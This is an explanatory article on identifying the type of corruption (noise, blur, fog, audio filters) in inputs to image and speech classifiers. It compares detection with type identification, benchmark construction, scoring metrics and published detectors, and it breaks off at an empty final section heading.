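# Identifying the type of corruption in image and audio inputs, and why it is harder than detecting a fault

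## What does it mean to diagnose a corrupted input?

Corruption diagnosis means identifying the kind of damage in an input to a machine-learning classifier. A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a one-second sound clip, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers mostly train classifiers on clean examples, but in use, the inputs pass through lenses, sensors, microphones and compression software, any of which can add noise, blur or other defects and make the classifier's answers less reliable. Diagnosis goes beyond detecting that something is wrong with the inputs by identifying the problem, so that a person or a program can do something about it.

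Suppose a camera at the front of a car feeds a program that recognises vehicles and pedestrians, and the program's accuracy starts to fall. If the cause is fog, the camera is working, and the sensible response is to slow down or hand control back to the driver. If the lens has slipped out of focus, it needs repair in a workshop, although deblurring software may recover some detail in the meantime. If the cause is sensor noise, the images need a noise filter. The wrong remedy can make things worse. Noise filters, for example, tend to smooth an image, so they can blur an out-of-focus image further.

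In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed how each component of a vehicle camera can fail and what engineers can do about it. Software can correct blur, heated lenses reduce condensation, commercial tools remove noise, and only a proper casing keeps water out. They found a remedy for essentially every individual failure, but no coordinated approach to all of them. Such an approach would have to identify which failure had occurred. A footnote in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to the carmaker Tesla, similarly matches remedies to causes: wipers for rain, headlights for darkness, and exposure compensation for light shining into the camera. The letter counts airborne obscurants, which would include fog, among the conditions that a vehicle cannot clear.

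### Corruptions, types and severities

A corruption is a change that degrades an input but leaves its correct label the same. A blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. The corruption type is the named kind of change, such as motion blur or shot noise (graininess from light arriving in discrete particles), and the severity is the strength of that change. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) represents a corruption setting as a pair (c, ℓ), where c is the type and ℓ is the severity level. In the standard image benchmarks, ℓ runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong).

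In that notation, a clean input x has the correct label y. A corruption turns x into x′ = T(x; c, ℓ) but leaves y unchanged. The base model f, the deployed classifier whose inputs we want to monitor, receives x′ and may no longer predict y. Diagnosis, or type identification, means identifying the corruption type c from x′ without access to x, and usually without knowing ℓ.

The condition that a corruption leaves the label unchanged is an idealisation. A severe enough corruption can turn a picture of a dog into a white rectangle, and nobody can say whether that still shows a dog.

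A corruption's type is also not quite the same as its cause, though the two sometimes correspond closely. *PHOEBI* (2026), a benchmark of bacteria photographed through a microscope, uses Gaussian blur to represent focus drift, added noise for a different camera or gain setting, and JPEG compression for the capture software. In other cases, different causes have similar effects. Ceccarelli and Secci note that a broken vibration-reduction unit produces much the same images as an out-of-focus lens, and that dust on the image sensor looks like dirt on the lens. The difference matters for repair, since anyone can wipe the outside of a lens, while dirt inside it may need specialised staff. Naming the type narrows down the possible repairs but may still leave more than one.

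Corruption is one way that the data a model receives in use can differ from its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, follow the usual division of these differences into two kinds. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, as with noise, blur or cartoon versions of familiar objects. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a classifier for cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane and has no correct answer available. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs of either kind, usually without identifying how they differ from the training data.

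The distinction matters in practice because common OOD detectors respond unequally to the two kinds of shift. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted a large collection of images by how much each differed from the training images in meaning (semantic shift) and, separately, in appearance (covariate shift). Most of the detectors they tested improved greatly as the semantic shift grew but changed little as the covariate shift grew. Their covariate shifts were differences in style and image quality more than the sensor and weather damage discussed here, so the result applies only loosely. Still, it suggests that a detector that works well on new classes may not detect a dirty lens.

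### The two tasks, stated formally

Detection classifies an input as clean or corrupted. In practice, a detector computes a score s(x) and, in the notation of *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), outputs 0 if s(x) < λ and 1 if s(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. This formula describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in general, and in corruption detection an output of 1 means the input is corrupted.

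Type identification assigns an input to one of K named types of corruption, and the model that does this is called a corruption classifier. In one version of the task, the possible outputs are 1 to K, and the other version adds 0, for "clean". A classifier without the clean option labels even a perfectly good photograph as corrupted, so it needs a detector in front of it. If its developers measure its accuracy only on corrupted inputs, that figure doesn't reflect false alarms. Whether naming a corruption is harder than detecting one can depend on whether the classifier has the clean option.

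*Robust-GCD* (2026) describes a system that uses separate stages to detect which images in an unlabelled collection are corrupted and to name the corruption. For detection, it measures the fine detail (the high-frequency content) in each image and computes how far the logarithm of that quantity lies from the median for clean images. Some corruptions raise the amount of fine detail and others lower it, so the score ignores the direction of the difference. To name the corruption, the other stage searches 18 families of synthetic corruption for the one that produces comparable damage on a clean image. Direction is a useful clue for naming because added noise usually raises the high-frequency content and blur lowers it.

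### Unusual, wrong or changed

Discussions of monitoring often conflate three questions about an input: whether it is unusual, whether the base model will get it wrong, and what changed in it.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define exactly when an input is unusual and when the base model gets it wrong. An input is unusual if it lies outside the in-distribution domain, which contains everything drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The model gets an input wrong if it lies outside the model's scope, the set of all inputs x for which the model's output f(x) is the true answer. The domain depends only on the task and the training data, while the scope depends on the particular model and changes whenever someone retrains the model. What changed in the input depends on neither the domain nor the scope, so a picture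 has the same motion blur whichever network receives it.

The answers can combine in almost any way:

| Input | Unusual? | Base model wrong? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly brightened photo, classified correctly | Arguably | No | Brightness |
| A badly defocused photo, misclassified | Yes | Yes | Defocus blur |
| An ordinary clean photo, misclassified | No | Yes | Nothing |
| An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier | Yes | Yes | Nothing; the class is new |

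The first row includes "arguably" because the boundary of the in-distribution domain is vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images step by step and found that at one level the model had lost about 13% of its accuracy but still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. Whether those images count as out of distribution is a matter of choice. Long and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap.

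The third row is the dangerous one. Guérin and colleagues argue that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. To test this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unusual input and accepts every ordinary one, and counted how many of the base model's errors it caught. They used two network designs and 27 test sets covering new classes, covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and deliberate attacks. Even for new classes, where the base model cannot be right, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. For covariate shifts, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

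Suppose a model answers correctly on 95% of 1,000 clean images and 80% of 1,000 corrupted ones, so it makes 50 errors on the first set and 200 on the second. A perfect corruption detector rejects all the corrupted images and none of the clean ones. It catches 200 of the 250 errors, a recall of 80%, but only 200 of its 1,000 rejections are errors, a precision of 20%. Improving the detector can't change either number, because it already makes no mistakes in detecting corruption.

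Li and colleagues argue that most out-of-distribution detectors do not measure whether an input is unusual. One common family measures whether the input produces internal features far from those seen in training. Another measures whether the model is uncertain which of its known labels to assign. A network that has only learned to tell trucks from cars may label a dog "truck" with high confidence, and a detector that relies on uncertainty would then fail to flag the image.

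Diagnosing a corruption helps in choosing a response to it. However, knowing that an image has motion blur is not enough to conclude that the base model misread it, and a diagnosis does not help with errors the model makes on clean inputs.

### Monitoring, diagnosis and response

In a working system, a monitor checks the base model or its inputs and raises an alarm. A corruption classifier then identifies the likely type of corruption, and a person or program acts on that diagnosis.

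Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *DEBUG-HD*, built such a chain around a small corruption classifier for devices with only kilobytes of memory. They ask "What input changes caused model failure?" rather than why the model fails on those inputs. To calibrate their accuracy monitor, they first ran the base model on clean data, computed its accuracy over every window of 100 consecutive inputs, and recorded the mean and standard deviation of these accuracies. The corruption classifier starts only when accuracy in the current window falls more than three standard deviations below that mean.

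That trigger is coarse. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the standard deviation over 100 inputs is 3 percentage points, so the alarm goes off below 81%. A corruption that lowers accuracy by five points would leave most windows above that line. This may be sensible for an always-on device, because it avoids diagnosing faults that do little harm. A harder problem in the field is that a deployed device doesn't have the correct labels, which the experimenters used to calculate accuracy directly. Its monitor has to estimate accuracy from something else, such as the base model's own uncertainty.

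The classifier in *DEBUG-HD* was trained only on corrupted inputs, so it cannot label an input as clean. It runs after a fault is detected and assigns a corruption type to every input. If accuracy fell because new kinds of objects had appeared in front of the camera, the classifier would still output a corruption type.

Diagnosing on the device can be preferable, even though a server could run a much larger model. Ghanathe and Wilton have in mind remote sensors with no connection to a server. Even where a connection exists, sending raw recordings can raise privacy and regulatory concerns, especially if the device lacks hardware for secure communication. Some applications, such as patient monitoring, cannot pause to transmit data. A passing fault may also be gone before anyone checks. The device could use its diagnosis to switch on a filter, or log it for the next technician.

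Diagnosis doesn't help if the system never raises an alarm. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports on nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone and includes software meant to detect when their view has degraded. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation had not concluded by July 2026, when NHTSA was still requesting data from Tesla.

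### How researchers score the two tasks

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more corrupted inputs but also flags more clean ones. To avoid judging a detector by one arbitrary threshold, researchers plot the share of corrupted inputs caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, called the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the unusual inputs. A widely used detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Some studies also report FPR@95, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged when the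 threshold is low enough to catch 95% of corrupted ones.

AUROC does not depend on how rare corrupted inputs are. If 100 images in 10,000 are corrupted, a detector might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag only 5% of the clean ones. Those rates are respectable, but 5% of 9,900 is 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the flagged images are corrupted. The AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, does reflect this, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as particularly informative when the inputs to be found are rare. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of corrupted inputs, which is 0.01 in this example and 0.5 on a test set that is half corrupted, so an AUPR figure means little unless that share is also reported.

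The usual measure for type identification is top-k accuracy, the share of inputs for which the true corruption type is among the classifier's k best guesses. Top-1 accuracy is the relevant figure if a program will act on the answer without human review, but top-3 may be enough if an engineer will check a shortlist.

With K equally common corruption types, guessing gives a top-k accuracy of k/K. That is 5.3% for top-1 and 15.8% for top-3 on the 19 types of the image benchmark CIFAR-10-C, and 6.7% and 20% on the 15 types of Tiny-ImageNet-C. The baseline for Ghanathe and Wilton's speech data is slightly uncertain because they give the number of corruptions as 11 but name 12. Guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 9.1% with 11 types and 8.3% with 12.

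## What do the image and audio benchmarks contain?

To measure how well a classifier identifies the type of corruption, researchers need inputs whose corruption type they already know. They usually create these inputs by using software to apply a chosen corruption to clean examples.

### The corrupted image sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard image sets. They applied 15 corruption types, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called the resulting set of 75 combinations ImageNet-C and made smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, from other collections. They also grouped the corruption types into four families and designed one extra type for each.

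| Family | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The families are only a rough guide to how a corrupted image looks or what would repair it. Brightness is in the weather family because daylight varies, but contrast is in the digital family even though it also depends on the lighting.

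CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 types of corruption at five severities to each of the 10,000 test images, which makes 95 versions of each image and 950,000 in total. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. Its validation set has 50 images per class, or 10,000 in total. Tiny-ImageNet-C has only the 15 main types of corruption, so it contains 75 versions of each validation image.

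Studies that use CIFAR-10-C can differ in how many corruption types they include. Ghanathe and Wilton use all 19 in *DEBUG-HD*, while Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) count 15 in *SNAP-UQ*, a method for monitoring small models.

### What the corruption functions do

Gaussian noise and shot noise both make an image grainy, but the grain depends on brightness in different ways. Let x be the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Gaussian noise adds a random number with the same standard deviation σ everywhere:

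x′ = x + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution.

Shot noise imitates the random variation in how many particles of light a sensor counts. For a pixel with original brightness x, the count N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λx and therefore variance λx. The corrupted brightness is x′ = N/λ, which has a standard deviation of √(x/λ), so brighter pixels get more noise. Speckle noise depends more strongly on brightness, with a standard deviation proportional to x.

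Suppose all three have a standard deviation of 0.16 at a fairly bright pixel, where x = 0.64. At a dark pixel with x = 0.04, Gaussian noise still has a standard deviation of 0.16, but shot noise has 0.04 and speckle noise only 0.01. (This ignores the clipping of values below 0 or above 1.)

Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again, so that blocks of neighbouring pixels end up the same colour. For fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a random texture with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills in a grid by repeatedly averaging neighbouring points and adding random offsets that shrink at each step. This produces large soft patches with finer detail inside them. Every image gets its own fog pattern, so a classifier can't learn to recognise fog by memorising a single pattern.

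Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image labelled "Gaussian noise" also has slight JPEG damage. Anyone who adds clean images for comparison should save them the same way. Otherwise, a detector could tell clean images from corrupted ones by their compression.

Severity levels are not equivalent across corruption types. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, misclassified 43.5% of clean ImageNet images. Averaged over the five severities, its error rate was 56.5% with changed brightness and 92.3% with impulse noise. A severity of 3 is therefore a position on one corruption's own scale, and is a poor guide to how much harm that corruption does compared with another.

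### From a robustness test to a naming task

Hendrycks and Dietterich made these sets to test robustness, meaning how well a classifier recognises the object in a damaged image. The correct answer for a blurred photo of a dog is "dog", and the corruption type is used only to organise the results. They asked researchers not to train networks on the benchmark's corruptions, because doing so would make a network seem more robust to unfamiliar damage than it was. They included the four extra types so that researchers could tune a method without using the main 15.

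Later work used the corruption type as the label. In *DEBUG-HD*, the correct answer for a blurred photo of a dog is "motion blur" rather than "dog". This requires training the corruption classifier on corrupted images, but the base model is still trained only on clean ones.

Ghanathe and Wilton train their classifier on all 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, including the four extra ones, so none is left to test how the classifier handles an unfamiliar corruption.

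### The corrupted Speech Commands sets

Audio has no equally established benchmark. Speech Commands contains one-second clips of people saying 35 different words, and Ghanathe and Wilton trained their base model to recognise ten of them, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". They first turn each clip into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. Each spectrogram has 49 time steps with 10 values each, or 490 numbers in total, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12,288 for a Tiny ImageNet image.

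The audio corruptions come from Audiomentations, a Python library for altering recordings. Gaussian noise adds hiss, and tanh distortion flattens the loudest peaks of the sound wave, much as an overloaded microphone does. A time mask silences part of the clip, and time stretch makes the speech faster or slower.

The other eight effects are filters, which change the balance between frequencies. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above a cutoff, and a high-pass filter removes those below it. A band-pass filter keeps only a band of frequencies, and a band-stop filter removes one. A high-shelf filter turns everything above a chosen frequency up or down, like the treble control on a stereo, and a low-shelf filter does the same below a chosen frequency, like the bass control. A peaking filter turns the frequencies around a chosen one up or down. Air absorption imitates the loss of high frequencies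 as sound travels, and the library's entry on PyPI, the index of Python packages, describes it as similar to a low-pass filter.

This list has 12 effects, although the stated count is 11. *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton's earlier paper (2024) on monitoring a small model's uncertainty, has the same mismatch. The 11 may be a miscount, since a table in *DEBUG-HD* that compares the corruptions with one another has a separate row for each of the 12.

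Lamaakal and colleagues also test on a corrupted version of Speech Commands, which has the same name, SpeechCmd-C, but different contents. They add room echo and recorded background noise, shift the pitch, stretch the time and filter the frequencies, all at five severities. Their spectrograms are also larger, with 40 frequency bands and 98 time steps.

Even within *SNAP-UQ*, the two descriptions of the corrupted Speech Commands set don't quite match. Echoes take up to 1.0 seconds to die away in one and up to 0.8 in the other. One includes low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters with random cutoffs, while the other has a single band-pass filter from 300 to 3,400 hertz and some compression of the loudness range. Accuracy figures on this set therefore mean little unless the version is specified. Lamaakal and colleagues say they release the exact settings and random seeds, which someone rebuilding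 the set would need.

### Clips with a label but no damage

Another problem is that audio effects with randomly drawn settings sometimes barely change the clip. In Audiomentations, the gain of *HighShelfFilter* and *LowShelfFilter* (how far the filter turns frequencies up or down) ranges by default from −18 to +18 decibels. At 0 decibels, either filter leaves the clip unchanged, but the clip still gets the label "high shelf" or "low shelf".

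The gain is unlikely to be exactly zero, but it is sometimes close. If the library draws gains evenly across the range, about 5.6% of clips (2 of the 36 decibels) receive a gain within one decibel of zero. A gain that small changes the amplitude of the affected frequencies by at most about 12%.

Other effects also have weak settings. The default cutoff in Audiomentations' *HighPassFilter* ranges from 20 to 2,400 hertz, and a cutoff near 20 hertz removes almost nothing from speech. The library's *TimeMask* silences 1% to 20% of a clip by default, and the silence may fall in a pause before or after the word. Its *AirAbsorption* depends on the distance to the microphone, and air absorbs very little over a short distance.

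A more serious risk is another default setting, under which both shelf filters apply their effect with a probability of 0.5. Using that value for all 12 types would leave half the clips unaltered but still labelled as corrupted. Even a perfect classifier could then identify the corruption type only in the altered half and would have to guess on the rest, for a top-1 accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/12, or about 54%.

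Ghanathe and Wilton specify version 0.32.0 of the library but not the settings they used. Their measurements suggest that they avoided leaving half the clips untouched, at least for some effects. They compared clean and corrupted versions of the same clips using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are, where 1 means identical. If half the clips were untouched, the average similarity should be about 0.5 or more. In two samples of 50 clips, the averages were 0.31 and 0.45 for Gaussian noise, and 0.40 in both samples for the band-stop filter.

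For the high shelf filter, however, the averages were 0.93 and 0.94, so the typical clip changed very little, although the averages can't show how many clips had a gain near zero. Some of the errors on this set may therefore come from labels that no classifier could recover from the sound.

The defaults given here come from the current Audiomentations documentation and may differ from those in version 0.32.0. According to the release notes, the next version changed at least one effect, so anyone rebuilding the set should use 0.32.0 and ask for the original settings.

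### Choices that change an accuracy figure

Two studies that use the same images and classifier can report quite different accuracies, because several choices about the test affect the result.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity of their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", but in *DEBUG-HD* Ghanathe and Wilton use only severity 5, the highest level. Strong damage usually leaves clearer traces, so their figures probably overstate how well the classifier would name mild corruptions. Using only severe corruptions suits a classifier that starts after a large drop in accuracy, but it would be a poor test of one meant to give early warning. In *QUTE*, where the task is to detect drops in accuracy, they instead draw equal numbers of images from all five severities.

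The task is easier with fewer corruption types. When Ghanathe and Wilton cut the CIFAR-10 list from 19 types to 12, top-1 accuracy rose from 68% to 79%. Random guessing improved by only three percentage points, and most of the gain came from removing types that resemble others on the list. Comparing CIFAR-10-C with Tiny-ImageNet-C can therefore mislead, because Tiny-ImageNet-C has four fewer types as well as larger images. The missing types include one of the noise types and one of the blur types.

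A clean class makes the task harder, particularly for mild corruptions, because "clean" becomes a plausible answer for all of them. If a clip had been through a shelf filter at almost zero gain, calling it clean would count as an error, even though that would be the most sensible answer. *DEBUG-HD* has no clean class, but *QUTE*'s list of corruptions for MNIST-C, a set of damaged handwritten digits, includes "identity", which leaves the image unchanged.

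Accuracy also depends on whether the classifier judges one input or several in a row. A dirty lens affects every image until someone cleans it, so a system can combine its answers over time. If a classifier names the type correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five answers is correct about 84% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, and if the classifier always mistakes one type for another, voting won't help.

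Identifying a corruption from a window of inputs also requires the type to stay the same throughout the window. In the test streams of Lamaakal and colleagues, the type changes every 200 inputs within each severity level, and they compute accuracy over windows of 100. After each change, the next 99 windows contain inputs from both types, so about half of all windows have no single correct label. That doesn't matter for detecting a drop in accuracy, which is their purpose, but it would matter for identifying the type of corruption.

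The last choice is how to divide the data between training and testing. CIFAR-10-C contains 95 versions of each photograph, and a random division would put some versions of the same photograph in both sets. The classifier might then be trained on a photograph of a dog with motion blur at severity 4 and tested on the same photograph at severity 5. Using only severity 5 removes these near-duplicates, but the training set may still include the test photograph with other corruptions. This would give the classifier some information about the undamaged photograph, which a deployed system would not have.

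It is safer to divide the photographs first and keep all versions of each one together, for instance by using 8,000 photographs for training and 2,000 for testing. Lamaakal and colleagues similarly build their development and test streams from separate source examples. In *DEBUG-HD*, Ghanathe and Wilton describe making training and test sets from the corrupted images but don't specify whether they kept versions of the same photograph together. Their classifier is small and has little capacity to memorise photographs, so any effect of having the same photographs in both sets may be modest. Measuring that effect would require repeating the experiment with separate photographs for training and testing.

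## How well can a system tell that an input is corrupted?

On a single mildly corrupted image, most published detectors do little better than guessing, even though they only have to choose between "clean" and "corrupted". They improve as the corruption gets stronger, and training on examples of the corruption can help.

### Turning a network's signals into one score

Most classifiers output a probability pₖ for each class k. The simplest detector takes the highest of these, the top-class confidence, and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be corrupted. Its score is s(x) = 1 − max pₖ, so if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.05.

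Entropy also takes the other classes into account. In bits, it is H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. If a network gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one class 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, its top-class confidence is the same, but the entropy is 1.5 bits.

Neither score separates a damaged photograph from a clean but ambiguous one, such as a face that could show either fear or surprise. To separate them, researchers often train several copies of the network from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. For M models,

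disagreement = H(average of the M predictions) − average of the M entropies.

If two models both give fear 0.5 and surprise 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does their average, so the disagreement is zero. If one gives fear 0.9 and the other gives surprise 0.9, the average is still an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. Disagreement is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge. The average of the models' entropies measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input.

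Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position* that models can all be confidently wrong in the same way, so a very strange input can get a low disagreement score. The score also can't exceed log M, so quite different degrees of damage may get similar scores. Aldomà and colleagues trained five models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The house numbers did not produce systematically higher disagreement than the CIFAR-10 images.

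Other detectors use the network's internal features, a list of numbers z that it computes before choosing a class. Developers record the mean μ_c of these features for each class c in the training data, and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which is the smallest value of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) across the classes. Unlike ordinary squared distance, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.

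All of these scores depend on how the corruption affects the base model. If training has made a network insensitive to brightness, a darkened image gives much the same probabilities and features as the original, so the scores barely change. Making a classifier more robust can therefore make corruption harder to detect. That may not matter while the answers remain correct, but a lens slowly slipping out of focus could go unnoticed. Measuring the pixels directly, as *Robust-GCD* does with fine detail, avoids this problem.

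### SNAP-UQ, a detector for small devices

A microcontroller rarely has room for several models. Lamaakal and colleagues designed SNAP-UQ to produce a score from one run of one network. In a trained network, the signals in one layer largely predict those in the next, and a corruption can disrupt this relationship even when the network's final confidence stays high.

SNAP-UQ checks the relationship at two points, one midway through the network and one near the end:

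1. A small matrix compresses the output of the previous layer into a summary of 32 to 128 numbers.
2. A linear predictor uses the summary to estimate the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each value aᵢ in the next layer.
3. The network computes the actual values, and the detector calculates the average squared error relative to the expected spread, e = (1/d) Σ ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)², where d is the number of values.
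4. A weighted average of e over the two points gives a single surprise score, S.
5. A logistic function turns S into a score between 0 and 1, U = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁S + β₂m))), where m is high when the network's confidence is low.

Suppose the predicted value is 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the actual value is 3.5. The error is three standard deviations, so this value contributes 3² = 9 to the sum. On ordinary inputs, the average contribution should be about 1.

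The predictors learn from the base model's ordinary training data, without class labels or corrupted examples. For each value, training minimises ½((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² + ½ log σᵢ². Without the second term, a predictor could make every error look small by always outputting a large σᵢ.

In the last step, Lamaakal and colleagues fit the three β values on a small labelled set that mixes clean inputs with corrupted or out-of-distribution ones. If U depended on S alone, this fitting would not change which inputs rank as more suspicious. But U also depends on m, and the fitted values determine how much low confidence counts, so the full method needs some supervision.

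The main test was whether SNAP-UQ could detect a fall in the base model's accuracy, which is not quite the same as detecting corruption. SNAP-UQ reached an AUPR of 0.66 on streams of handwritten digits and 0.65 on corrupted speech, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for a baseline that uses the output probabilities. It also detected the falls sooner, with a median delay of 24 frames instead of 42 on digits, and 41 instead of 67 on speech. The AUPR that random guessing would get depends on how the researchers assembled the streams, so the AUPR scores are better for comparing the two detectors than for judging how good either one is.

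Lamaakal and colleagues also tested how well SNAP-UQ could identify which clean and corrupted inputs the base model misclassified. Its lead over the baseline was largest on digits, where it had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.75 for the baseline and 0.87 for Ghanathe and Wilton's *QUTE*, which adds extra output layers to the base model. SNAP-UQ, the baseline and QUTE scored 0.87, 0.84 and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, and 0.94, 0.90 and 0.91 on speech. A detector could score this well while missing every corrupted input that the base model still classifies correctly.

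### Mild corruptions are hard to detect

Tests on CIFAR-10-C measure corruption detection more directly. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUPR at each severity, averaged over all 19 corruption types. It compares plain top-class confidence with several methods that train a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, including evidential deep learning (EDL), from 2018, and the paper's own method, DAPPr.

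| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.659 | 0.699 | 0.750 |
| EDL | 0.548 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.659 | 0.702 |
| DAPPr | 0.588 | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.797 |

Each set of corrupted images is the same size as the clean test set, so half the inputs are corrupted and guessing would score 0.50. At severity 1, plain confidence scores only 0.06 above guessing and DAPPr only 0.09. EDL does worse than plain confidence at every severity, even though it is designed to measure uncertainty.

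DAPPr's score in this test is 1 minus the top class's share of the total evidence, which is almost the same form as plain confidence. The improvement comes from how the network learns, so getting it requires retraining the base model.

*GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) uses the same test and lists the same baseline figures, but it counts corrupted images as the positives, while Ni and colleagues describe clean images as the positives. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an AUPR of 0.50 either way, but the choice can change a real detector's score. Small differences between the new methods in the two papers therefore mean little.

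GEM-FI, a method from Mohammed and colleagues, was much better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of objects than mild corruption. It scored 0.903 at separating CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects. At severity 2 on CIFAR-10-C, the same kind of score was only 0.594, below the 0.619 of plain confidence. Mohammed and colleagues explain that a mildly corrupted image can still contain enough evidence of its class to keep the network confident.

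These averages over all thresholds don't show how many corrupted images a detector in use would flag. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa et al., 2025) gives figures for a fixed threshold, set so that 95% of correctly classified clean images would pass. The tests used CIFAR-100-C, with 13 types of corruption, and two base models, the convolutional network VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

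One study compared plain confidence with its own method, MACS, which needs no corrupted examples. At each of many layers, MACS estimates how strongly the internal signals support each class. It then compares the pattern across layers with the usual pattern for the class the network predicts. If the middle layers support "truck" but the network predicts "dog", the match is poor and the input looks suspicious.

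| Share of images flagged | Clean | Mildest corruption | Strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain confidence | 12% | 19% | 32% |
| VGG16, MACS | 12% | 21% | 46% |
| ViT-B/16, plain confidence | 10% | 16% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16, MACS | 10% | 19% | 43% |

The clean column is calculated from the paper's results. Its values exceed 5% because the detectors also flag over a third of the clean images that the base model gets wrong. With plain confidence on VGG16, a mildly corrupted image is only about 1.5 times as likely as a clean one to be flagged. Even MACS misses more than half of the most strongly corrupted images.

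### Some types barely affect the score

An average over many corruption types can also hide large differences between them. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, to recognise facial expressions, and used disagreement among the five to separate clean photographs from corrupted ones. The AUROC was 0.688 for impulse noise and 0.657 for Gaussian noise, but only 0.531 for changed contrast and 0.504, about chance, for elastic deformation, which warps the image slightly.

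Detection remained limited when the damage was severe. At the highest severity, a single model's accuracy fell from 85% to 61%, but the AUROC for disagreement averaged only 0.699 across five corruption types, compared with 0.663 for plain confidence. Which score was better also depended on the corruption type. The AUROC for disagreement was 0.111 higher than for confidence on pixelation, but 0.042 lower when something covered the centre of the face.

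Ambiguous clean faces caused many of the false alarms. Inoshita and Ueno had ten human votes on the expression in each photograph, so they knew which faces people found hard to read. With the threshold set to reject 70% of corrupted images, the disagreement score also rejected 82% of the ambiguous clean faces, and plain confidence rejected 90%. Disagreement separated damage from ambiguity better than confidence did, but both scores rejected a larger share of ambiguous clean faces than of corrupted images.

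Combining several inputs helps a monitor detect a lasting corruption as well as name it, because the monitor can average their scores. Suppose the scores of clean and corrupted images follow normal distributions of equal width. An AUROC of 0.70 then puts their means about 0.74 standard deviations apart. Averaging over 25 independent images makes both distributions five times narrower, which raises the AUROC above 0.99. The same averaging would raise the AUROC of 0.504 for elastic deformation only to about 0.52. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a camera would need more than 25 of them to get the same improvement. A run of difficult but clean scenes could also raise the average and cause a false alarm.

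### Training a detector on corrupted examples

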